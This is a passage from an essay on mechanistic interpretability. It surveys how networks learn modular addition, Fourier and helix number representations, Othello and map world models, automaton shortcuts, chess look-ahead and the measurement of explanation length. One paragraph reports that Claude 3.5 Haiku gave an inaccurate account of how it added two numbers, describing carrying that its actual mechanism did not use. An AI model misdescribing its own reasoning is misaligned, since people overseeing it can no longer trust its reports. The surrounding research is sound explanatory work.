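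The result has held up elsewhere. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), networks learned modular addition and subtraction in several artificial languages, and for each one a small set of waves was necessary for the solution and enough to preserve it. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) offers a reason why waves appear. It shows that training a simpler, two-layer network drives each neuron towards one frequency from almost any starting weights.

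### Grokking

The network didn't start with this method. Its accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100% while its accuracy on other pairs stayed low, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, accuracy on the other pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late, sudden generalisation grokking.

Nanda and colleagues could see what happened in between because they knew which frequencies the finished network would use. They removed those frequencies from earlier versions of the network and measured the damage to performance on the training pairs. The removal did little damage during the first 1,400 passes, so the network was memorising. The damage then grew steadily until about pass 9,400, which means the network was coming to rely on the rotation method, although its test accuracy had not yet improved. Test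 accuracy jumped between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorised answers faded.

They attribute the change to weight decay, a training setting that shrinks every weight a little at each step. Weights then stay large only if they reduce errors enough to offset the shrinking. Memorisation and rotation both fit the training pairs, but rotation does so with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, their networks did not grok. With enough training pairs, accuracy rose on both sets together. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise describes a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit competing during training, and hypothesises that for modular addition no other family of circuits matters for the loss.

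This shows ordinary training replacing a long mechanism with a short one, which is encouraging for anyone who wants short explanations. But it happened under special conditions, with one task, a few thousand examples, up to 40,000 passes over the data and strong weight decay. Nikankin and colleagues saw no comparable replacement during Pythia-6.9B's training, where the heuristics accumulated. Nanda and colleagues note that larger models use more and larger circuits on harder tasks.

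### The pizza algorithm

A network can solve modular addition perfectly without using the clock algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found a different algorithm in some of them. It starts with the same circle, but takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding their angles.

On a 12-hour clock, 8 and 7 sum to 3, and their midpoint lies in the direction of half past seven. The numbers 1 and 2 also sum to 3, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards half past one. Every pair that sums to 3 has its midpoint on this line through the centre, and each other answer has its own line. The network therefore has to determine which line the midpoint is on or closest to. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

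The method is weak on pairs of numbers from opposite sides of the clock. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, though their sums are 8 and 10. On a 59-hour clock no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still have midpoints near the centre, where the slices are thin. The network compensates by using several circles, which fail on different pairs. A pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle left and 91.4% with three.

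This weakness also reveals which algorithm a network uses. The logit of the right answer should shrink in a pizza network as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle, while in a clock network it shouldn't depend on how far apart they are. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in their main pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits and the clock formula about 75%.

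In their main comparison, the clock network had normal attention, while the pizza network's attention was fixed to weight every position equally. This is a plausible reason the two networks learned different algorithms, because the clock has to multiply numbers from different positions, which attention can do, while the pizza needs only absolute values, which neurons compute easily. When the researchers blended the two designs in varying proportions, the networks switched from pizza to clock as attention grew stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. They also report that small changes in settings and starting weights could lead to different algorithms on the same training data.

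In the same study, Zhong and colleagues found that only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained represented the numbers as circles. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left their algorithms for later work. The test for a circle was strict, so some of these networks may have come close to passing. Still, the networks with a known compact algorithm were a minority, even on a task where compact algorithms exist and perfect accuracy is common.

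Those other networks may still have a short explanation, because a mechanism can look irreducible just from being described in the wrong terms. Modular multiplication once looked like a case with no short explanation, because its representations seemed to need waves of every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this is an artefact of using waves suited to addition. When the clock has a prime number of hours, every number except 0 is a power of some fixed base, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. With seven hours and base 3, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵. Both 3⁵ and 12 leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. When the numbers are reordered by exponent, a few waves are enough, and the network turns out to be running a clock again.

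### Waves in language models

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found circles in GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, after training it further on sums of two numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7% of new ones right. It isn't obvious that circles would help with ordinary addition, because it doesn't wrap round.

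They found Fourier features, parts of the model's internal state that rise and fall in regular waves as a number grows. The distance from one peak to the next is the wave's period. For "Put together 15 and 93", whose answer is 108, a wave with period 2 raises the logit of every even number. Waves with periods 5 and 10 raise the logits of numbers ending in 8. Waves with long periods have broad peaks, so they raise the logits of all numbers near 108. The five largest waves were enough to single out 108.

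To see what each type of wave does, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of the attention layers, the MLPs or both.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 99.1% correct | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Periods of about 10 or less | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors fit the explanation well. The model tended to miss by 10, 50 or 100 without long waves in the MLPs, but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in attention, it missed by less than 6.

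Training on addition alone didn't produce these features. The same design trained from scratch reached 94.4% accuracy but had no short-period waves, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2 small reached only 54% from scratch, but 100% when the researchers gave it number representations from a model pretrained on ordinary text. So the useful waves come from pretraining, and a network can get most sums right without them.

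The evidence is weaker for models that were not fine-tuned on arithmetic. GPT-J and Phi-2, given four worked examples, showed similar waves, and 93% and 73% of their errors, respectively, were multiples of 10. Zhou and colleagues found the same error pattern in GPT-4 and other closed models, and hypothesise that these models also use Fourier features. But any method that treats the last digit separately would make such errors, including the school method when a carry is forgotten. Nikankin and colleagues also object that the main results come from a fine-tuned model.

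### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, avoided that last objection by studying GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B without further training, on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They propose that these models represent a number a with nine quantities: a itself, and a cosine and sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair describes a circle, and a itself adds a steady climb, so the proposed representation is a helix with four circles.

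They tested it by changing the first number in a prompt, then patching in either the model's true internal state for the original number or only the helix, the nine-quantity version of that state. In GPT-J, the true state raised the logit of the original answer by up to 8.34, and the helix raised it by up to 7.21, or 86% as much. The nine directions in which the state varies most raised it by only 6.13, so the helix does better than a generic summary of the same size.

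To add a and b, GPT-J uses a few attention heads to bring their helices to the equals sign. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and those from layer 19 onwards turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this as the clock algorithm, but they have not found how the MLPs combine the two helices. They suspect the MLPs use trigonometric identities but couldn't isolate that computation. They also found the a + b helix less influential in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models, and they accept that the clock may be one method among several.

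Their study of single neurons gives some idea of how long this explanation is. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons (4,587) were enough to complete 80% of the sums when the rest were set to their averages. The researchers then replaced the input to each of these neurons with a formula built from the waves for a, b and a + b, and kept roughly 75% of the performance. Each formula has 27 adjustable numbers, compared with the neuron's 4,096 incoming weights. Together, the formulas still have about 124,000 adjustable numbers, and they don't describe what the neurons write out. An account that reproduces most of what the neurons do is therefore much longer than the statement "GPT-J adds by rotating helices".

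The helix also fits other tasks less well than addition. It did better than the generic summary at subtracting 23, but worse at multiplying by 1.5 and at whole-number division by 5. Any irregular rules might be easier to find in these tasks than in addition.

### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, adds 36 and 59. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated patterns, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLPs whose units, called features, are more specialised. They mapped the connections between features and treated the resulting diagrams as hypotheses to test by changing features in the original model.

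They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer and activates features for sums near 92. The other uses the last digits. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 promotes answers ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The rough path does the job of the carry, because it determines whether the answer is 85 or 95. A mechanism like this would help explain why Baeumel and colleagues had trouble finding a carry in Llama3-8B, although nobody has shown that the two models work alike. The evidence from Haiku is less quantitative than the helix results. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they try, across all kinds of task.

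### Rules or waves

Haiku's two paths appear to be heuristics, one a rule about ranges and the other a rule about last digits. Zhou and colleagues found the same two in GPT-2-XL, where long waves gave the rough size of the answer and short waves gave its last digit.

Many of the heuristics in Llama3-8B can also be described in terms of waves. "The result is even" matches the peaks of a wave with period 2, and "the result ends in 5" matches one point in the cycle of the period-10 wave. "Between 150 and 180" could be the top of a long wave. If the neurons get their patterns from a few shared waves, a description of those waves could replace much of the list of rules. The bag of heuristics and the helix would then describe the same mechanism at different levels.

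The translation can be too easy, however, because any pattern over a finite set of numbers is a sum of waves if you allow enough of them. The claim has content only if a few waves are enough. Some of the rules Nikankin and colleagues list also don't fit the waves that others have found. Those waves have periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100, so any pattern built from them alone repeats every 100 numbers and has the same value at 8 and 108. But a neuron that responds to multiples of 8 must respond to 8 and not to 108. Kantamneni and Tegmark used only numbers below 100, where this problem hardly arises, while Nikankin and colleagues went up to 1,000. A neuron could combine the waves with the helix's straight line, or use periods nobody has looked for, but then the description gets longer.

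An experiment could test whether the later neurons all read the same shared waves or follow separate rules. It would use neurons that already have heuristic labels, and a sum such as 134. At the equals sign, the experimenter would turn every shared circle to its position for 130 and change nothing else, so that all the waves indicate a sum ending in 0. If the later neurons all read these waves, those labelled "ends in 4" should become inactive and those labelled "ends in 0" should become active, together and by predictable amounts. If the rules are separate, only some of the neurons will change, and an explanation will have to record which. The experimenter should also compare the lengths of the two descriptions when each reproduces the model equally well, including its errors.

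As of October 2026, no published study seems to have run this experiment. The closest is *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026), which examined how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would for plain numbers, and later converts 14 to February. It represents months on a circle but does not compute the answer by rotating six months around it.

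For this sum it relies on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group pushes the model's state towards the right point on its own circle. The group with period 2 contains two neurons. One is active when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers make an even sum. Nikankin and colleagues' method would probably label both neurons as rules about remainders, but here they are also the two parts of a single wave.

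Feucht and colleagues also located the waves using plain addition and then altered them in questions about months, weekdays and hours. Changing the sum for "four months after March" from 7 to 6, for example, should make the model answer June instead of July. Such changes generally shifted the answers as intended, which is strong evidence that the model uses the same waves for addition and for these questions. However, they had to make the waves ten times their normal strength, which suggests that other information also affects the answer.

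This supports the shared-wave reading of addition in one layer of one model. It doesn't show how many of the 3,200 addition neurons that Nikankin and colleagues studied would fit that reading. Feucht and colleagues selected neurons that write to the part of the state that holds the sum, left the other layers running, and didn't compare their groups with the heuristic labels. The numbers they added went only up to 100, so rules about 8 or 13 remain untested. Nobody has shown anything similar for multiplication or division.

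### When the model writes out its working

Almost all these studies look at a model that must answer in one step, right after the equals sign. Models often do harder sums by writing out the steps. If a model writes that 4 and 8 make 12, puts down the 2 and carries the 1, the carry is now in the text, and the network can read it at the next step. Each step might still use a bag of heuristics for a very small sum, but the whole procedure is the school method, which a study of any single step would miss.

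A model that writes out its working could have a short explanation, since the text sets out much of the procedure, but only if the model really used that working. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, but they had found it using a different method. Working can affect an answer only if it comes first, and the model gave this description afterwards.

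Feucht and colleagues' results include a case where this could help. Llama-3.1-8B gives the wrong answer when asked which month is twenty months after October. When the researchers copied the model's internal state from month questions it got wrong into a plain addition prompt, the model gave the correct sum 63% of the time. For the October question, that sum is 10 + 20 = 30. So on the questions it gets wrong, the model usually adds correctly but fails to convert the sum to a month. A model that first wrote down 30, then subtracted 24 to get 6, would only have to name the sixth month.

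## Models that track a game, a map or a machine

The school method and the clock take a fixed number of steps for numbers of a given size. Other tasks need more steps as the input gets longer, because the network has to keep track of something that changes, such as the position in a board game. There is usually an obvious compact algorithm, which is to remember the current state and update it after each input. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't repeat the update indefinitely and may need another method.

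### The board inside an Othello model

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and all the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an 8-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It received each game as a list of squares, such as C5 or F4, with no information about the board, the colours or the rules, and it learned to predict the next move. Because the moves were random, the best it could do was spread its prediction over all the legal ones. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A copy trained without any game that opens on C5, a quarter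 of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02%, so the model hadn't just memorised games.

Li and colleagues tested whether the model keeps a record of the board by training classifiers, known as probes, to tell from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the 26% or more on an untrained network. Probes that were small neural networks got as few as 1.7% wrong, so the model seemed to store the board in a complicated form.

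*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that Othello-GPT represents the board in a simple form. It records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it is black or white, so every disc's label switches after each turn. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty were up to 99.6% accurate. As with modular multiplication, the representation had looked complicated because researchers described it in the wrong terms.

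The model also uses this board. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner in the model's activations by adding the direction that their probe had found for "mine" or "yours". They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit cut the average number of mismatches per position from 2.72 to 0.10. Li and colleagues had got similar results with a more elaborate edit, even for boards that no legal game can reach, where a memorised list of positions would be useless.

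Othello-GPT isn't unique in representing the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board.

### Local rules for the board

Othello-GPT has to turn the list of moves into a board, and the board into a set of legal moves. The probes show that the model's activations encode the board, but not how the model computes it. In 2024, researchers looked for the answer in the model's neurons and found many rules, each covering a small part of the board.

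One neuron in the second layer is active if the latest move was A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". A4 is on the edge of the board, and the other three squares follow it in a line towards the centre. D4 always holds a disc, because it is one of the four squares filled at the start. So if B4 and C4 are occupied too, there is a good chance that the player who took A4 has just captured discs along this line.

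The check on B4 depends on a neuron in the first layer that suppresses the A4 neuron. If B4 appears earlier in the list of moves, three attention heads switch off the first-layer neuron, and the A4 neuron can become active.

The rule is sometimes wrong. If the move at A4 captured discs along a different line, B4 or C4 may still belong to the other player, but the neuron pushes the model towards "yours" anyway. In those cases the model settles on the right owner only in later layers. Its estimates for many squares rise and fall over the first few layers, as one would expect if it were combining many fallible rules. The neuron also doesn't apply its rule anywhere else on the board, so the model seems to need separate neurons for different places, where a programmer would write one rule for all lines.

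The model also has local rules for finding legal moves. A move is legal if an unbroken line of enemy discs runs from the empty square to one of the player's own discs. Counting every square, direction and length of line gives 1,036 such patterns. Many neurons are active for a small group of patterns that all make the same move legal. Three of the later layers alone contain near-perfect detectors of this kind for 75.2% of the patterns.

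Ablating (switching off) one of these detectors in the middle or later layers lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and hardly changed the probability of other moves. In the last layer, ablating one raised the probability of its move by 15%, so the detectors there suppress their moves, possibly to keep the prediction even across all the legal moves. The 1.5% effect may be small because other neurons make up for the missing one, as seems to happen with arithmetic heuristics, or because each detector doesn't matter much.

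Some neurons depend on how many moves the players have made, not on the board. These could help because a corner, for example, is never legal in the first few moves and is more likely to be legal late in the game.

The researchers' best guess was that Othello-GPT uses a bag of independent heuristics, but they said they couldn't rule out that it also uses a single succinct algorithm. Their evidence on the first step is limited, because they traced only one heuristic about a disc's owner in detail.

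Dividing the computation into two steps, first the board and then the legal moves, is also too simple. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the model often has the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in the game, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler method may work without the full board. But editing the internal board in these late positions also changed the predicted moves, reducing mismatches from 1.99 to 0.11. The model seems to use both methods at once, so a complete explanation would have to cover both.

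### Too few layers to go move by move

A person following a game of Othello updates their picture of the board after every move. Othello-GPT can't do this for a whole game, which can last 60 moves, because each layer can read only what lower layers computed for earlier moves. Suppose the model has computed the board after move 20 in layer 5. It can use that to compute the board after move 21 in layer 6 at the earliest, then move 22 in layer 7 and move 23 in layer 8, which is its last layer.

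So the model has to process many moves at once, without knowing the exact board each move changed. Rules that are probably right, with later rules to correct them, may be close to the best a network with this architecture can do. If so, the bag of heuristics in Othello-GPT is better evidence about its architecture than about how training works in general.

An algorithm can also be hard to recognize when its steps run in parallel. A short program for finding legal moves would go through the squares one by one and check each line. If it ran all these checks at once on separate hardware, an observer would see 1,036 local detectors and no program. The whole list would still follow from the definition of a legal move, which fits in one sentence. Much of the second half of Othello-GPT may therefore have a short explanation, apart from which neuron detects which patterns and how well. Nobody has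 a similarly short description of the rules for working out who owns each disc, though one might be possible if the A4 rule had a counterpart on every line.

### Shortcuts through a machine

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, worked out in general what a transformer can do when it has too few layers to go step by step. They studied automata, simple machines with a limited number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them:

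```
new state = δ(old state, input)
```

A light switch is an automaton with two states, on and off, and two inputs, "toggle" and "do nothing". Another example is a corridor of four squares, where each input moves someone one step left or right unless a wall is in the way. The obvious way to find the final state after 100 inputs is to update the state 100 times, once for each input. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if the number of layers it needs grows more slowly than the number of inputs.

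Shortcuts exist because a network can combine inputs before it has computed the state. For each square in the corridor, this table shows where each single step leads and where a step right followed by a step left leads.

| Start | Right | Left | Right, then left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The last column gives the result for every possible starting square, so a network can compute that column without knowing where the person is. It can combine steps 1 and 2 at the same time as steps 3 and 4, and so on, then combine the pairs into fours and the fours into eights. Combining a hundred steps this way takes seven rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that transformers can simulate every finite automaton this way, with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

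For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough however long the sequence is. The corridor needs only two. In the general construction for this case, though, the width of each layer can grow exponentially with the number of states.

These constructions are exact, but training might not find them. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. In networks trained on a corridor, they found attention heads that pick out the latest visit to a wall, as in their two-layer construction. They don't claim the other networks follow their constructions.

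The same networks did much worse on sequences of a different kind, and the light switch shows why. One shortcut is to count the toggles and check whether the count is odd. Attention can add up all the toggles at once, and an MLP then has to convert the count into "on" or "off". In training, each input was a toggle with probability one half, so the count after 100 inputs was usually near 50 and almost never above 70. Training therefore does little to teach the MLP whether 83 is odd. Test sequences with many more toggles produce counts that never came up in training.

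The results fit this explanation. Accuracy fell as the share of toggles moved away from one half, and the networks failed on counts missing from their training. Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. A recurrent network, which updates a stored state after each input, stayed perfectly accurate in both tests. It only has to learn four cases, because the switch is either on or off and the input is either a toggle or not. All four come up constantly in training, whereas the shortcut has to handle 101 possible counts, many of them rare.

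Such a network is unreliable, but it doesn't need a long explanation. Even if the MLP learned each count as a separate fact and got some of them wrong, a table of its answers would take only 101 bits. Anyone with that table could predict the network's failures on sequences of up to 100 inputs.

Liu and colleagues also trained transformers that don't take the shortcut. They had the model write out the state after each input, like writing out a sum column by column, and made its attention favour recent text. The model then learned the step-by-step method and stayed accurate on longer sequences and on sequences with different shares of toggles.

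### A map of Manhattan

A network that mostly gives legal answers may not be keeping track of anything. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

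They therefore propose testing longer continuations. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, a model should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, some continuation is legal after one sequence but not the other, and the model should accept it only where it is legal.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers they had trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride consisted of a start, a destination and a list of directions such as north or south-west. Almost all the models' turns were legal, and the models usually found the shortest route. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by a model's routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The models also became much worse at reaching the destination when they were forced to take detours. The researchers concluded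 that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

One of these models contains a good map of the city, although the models' good predictions seem to come from a tangle of local rules. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of a 48-layer model trained on random walks through the city. They found a direction in the activations for each intersection, and in the best layer they could read off 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the model also represented the streets, they inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the model a turn to make and checked which other intersections became more active. The correct neighbour gained the most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%.

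The model also uses this map. When the researchers changed the model's recorded position to an intersection next to the goal, it took the turn that led there in at least one test ride for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. A separate part of its activations encodes the direction to the destination. Without that part, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant goals.

The model makes illegal turns mostly because it loses track of the taxi's position. It has to fit more than 4,500 intersections into a small part of its activations, so the directions that represent them overlap. If the signal for the true position is weak, the signal for another intersection can become stronger, and the model outputs a turn that is legal at that intersection. This is most likely when a ride has already been long and the destination is still far away. Such situations made up 0.1% of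 the model's training but 5.4% of the rides used to reconstruct the map.

Beckmann and colleagues tested this by intervening on the illegal turns where another intersection had taken over from the true one. Strengthening the signal for the true position cut the probability of an illegal turn by 56%, and removing the interference cut it by 80%. The model often confuses intersections that have the same legal turns, because their directions tend to be similar. It then still proposes a legal turn and can recover its position afterwards.

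They also repeated the test in which two routes lead to the same intersection. In all 146 pairs they inspected, the model had placed both routes at the correct intersection, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures came from the length and difficulty of the whole ride.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Vafa and colleagues define recovering a map in terms of the routes a model accepts. By that definition, the model has not recovered Manhattan, whatever its activations contain, because it accepts routes that don't exist. Such a failure shows that the network as a whole doesn't follow a procedure that is right on every input, but it doesn't show what has gone wrong inside. A network with a bad map, one with a good map and poor position-tracking, and one with no map at all can propose the same illegal turn. Beckmann and colleagues traced the failures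 in the random-walk model, but models trained on shortest routes could fail for other reasons.

The taxi model also shows that an explanation can be long but still far shorter than the network. Manhattan has 9,846 streets in Vafa and colleagues' data. Listing them takes about 286,000 bits, with 13 bits for the intersection at each end and 3 for the street's direction. The regular grid would allow a shorter list, but nobody could reduce it to a few lines. The network is far larger, with about 1.5 billion weights. Explaining its errors would again take longer than explaining the task, because the errors depend on how the network's directions for the intersections overlap. Describing 4,516 directions in the 244 dimensions that cover 90% of their variation would take about 1.1 million numbers.

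### Looking ahead in chess

In chess, the network is given the whole board and doesn't have to reconstruct it, but it may need to track positions that haven't happened yet. Chess programs written by people do this by trying out moves and replies. A network could instead rely on patterns in the current position, such as a knight that attacks two pieces at once, and with enough of these patterns it might play well.

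*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines which of these a strong network does. It studies Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine at the time. The engine normally combines a network with a search program, but the researchers used only the network, a 15-layer transformer that takes in one position and scores every legal move. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a token, so researchers can look at what it computes on each square.

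"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles that the chess network Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only if one considers the rook move.

If Leela looks ahead, it should hold important information on h4 before anything has moved there. To test this, the researchers made a small change to each position that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position and patched it one square at a time, replacing the activity on that square with the activity from the altered position. In one of the later layers, patching the square of the third move (h4 in the example) had a large effect, enough to lower the probability of the right move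 from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, the most influential other square had less than a third of that effect on the log-odds.

They also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first, here from h4 to g6. They cut this link, which is one of about 1.5 million attention values. In more than 10% of puzzles, this was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Cutting the head's 4,095 other links together had a much smaller effect.

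Other heads each connect squares that are one move apart for a particular piece, such as a knight, bishop or rook. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from reading the square of the third move, the network could no longer compute what the piece would do there. This caused at least as much damage in 60% of the puzzles they tested. A simple probe could read the third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

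This is strong evidence that Leela does more than react to patterns on the current board. It represents a particular future move, works out some of the consequences and uses them to choose its first move. But the puzzles were chosen because they are hard to solve without looking ahead, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela does this in every position. They also don't have a precise description of the algorithm. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that this varies greatly with the position. The short statement "Leela looks ahead" therefore leaves out when it does so and how far.

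It also leaves out what Leela does with the result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which some earlier layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. These "forgotten puzzles" also showed signs of look-ahead, though somewhat weaker ones. In 63.4% of them, the right move ranked first until the last MLP.

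The right move in these puzzles usually involves a sacrifice, and Leela mostly replaced it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong here. When they reduced the weight that the network gives to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. That supports their account, but on a general set of puzzles, the changed network also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Part of the gain may therefore come from bolder play, which suits puzzles, rather than from undoing the override. They haven't found how the network implements the preference for safety.

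Leela's training doesn't explain the mistakes either. The network learns to imitate the choices of the full engine with search, and that engine would have put 93.1% of its weight on the right move in the forgotten puzzles. Leela seems to combine look-ahead with learned preferences, so an explanation must include which of them determines its move in a given position. An explanation based only on look-ahead would predict the right move in the forgotten puzzles, all of which Leela gets wrong.

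## Measuring how long an explanation has to be

Nobody seems to have published the length of any explanation of how Llama3-8B adds, but the details that Nikankin and colleagues give are enough for a rough estimate. The model can write an answer as a single token only if it is below 1,000, which leaves about 500,000 pairs of numbers. Each answer takes 10 bits, so a table of them all takes 5 million bits. A two-line Python program that prints the same answers has fewer than 60 characters and takes under 500 bits. (It is shorter than the school method, at about two thousand bits, because addition is built into Python.)

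The list of labelled neurons falls between the two. There are at most about 4,600 possible labels for addition, most of them digit patterns, so picking one takes about 12 bits. Recording which 200 of a layer's roughly 14,000 neurons are on the list takes at most another 8 bits per neuron. At 20 bits each, the 3,200 neurons take 64,000 bits, or somewhat more if some have several labels.

The neurons are far larger. Llama3-8B computes a neuron's activity by multiplying two weighted sums, so each neuron has two sets of incoming weights and one set of outgoing weights. Each set contains 4,096 numbers, usually stored in 16 bits each.

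| Description | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Program that adds | under 60 characters × 8 | under 500 |
| Labels of the addition neurons | 3,200 × 20 | 64,000 |
| Table of answers | 500,000 × 10 | 5 million |
| Weights of the same neurons | 3,200 × 3 × 4,096 × 16 | 630 million |

The labels are nearly 10,000 times shorter than the weights. If the labels were enough to predict what the model does, the bag of heuristics would have a short explanation, even though it contains thousands of rules.

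These descriptions are incomplete because they leave out the strengths. "Result between 150 and 180" doesn't specify how active the neuron becomes, or how much it adds to the logit of 158 compared with 159. If one 16-bit number per neuron were enough to specify this, the explanation would grow to about 115,000 bits. If every neuron needed its own number for each of the 1,000 possible answers, the strengths alone would take 51 million bits, ten times the size of the table of answers. Nobody has worked out which is closer to the truth.

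The labels are also approximate. Nikankin and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active when the second operand is between 105 and 205, which their program would label "100 to 200". They fitted the labels on operands from 0 to 300, which covers less than a fifth of the 500,000 pairs. They also didn't test whether a substitute for the neurons, built from the labels alone, gives the same answers and makes the same mistakes as the model.

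A natural benchmark for that last test is the Python program plus a list of the model's errors, which together describe its answers exactly. If the model gets 5% of the sums wrong, the list has 25,000 errors and the full description takes about 730,000 bits, though it doesn't explain the mechanism. An explanation based on the rules should reproduce the same errors in fewer bits, or else knowing the rules hasn't shortened the description of the model's answers.

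So the length of an explanation means little without a measure of how well it accounts for the network. Researchers have tried two ways of scoring both together, one based on proofs and the other on surprise.

### Proofs about a small network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations into proofs that a network has at least a certain accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, from different random starting weights, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer with a single attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

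These networks have a short explanation. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, then copies what it attends to. On the input 20, 7, 45, 12, almost all the attention goes to 45, so the network outputs 45.

To prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy, the researchers write a program that takes the network's weights and returns a percentage. They show mathematically that the true accuracy can't be lower than this percentage, whatever the weights are. Running the program makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so they measure that length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

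At one extreme, a brute-force program tries all 16.8 million inputs and returns the exact accuracy. At the other, the trivial proof that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. A compact proof lies between these extremes and requires some understanding of the network.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Uses the network's layout and some of the explanation | about 34 million | 95.3% |
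| Uses the whole explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Trivial | none | 0% |

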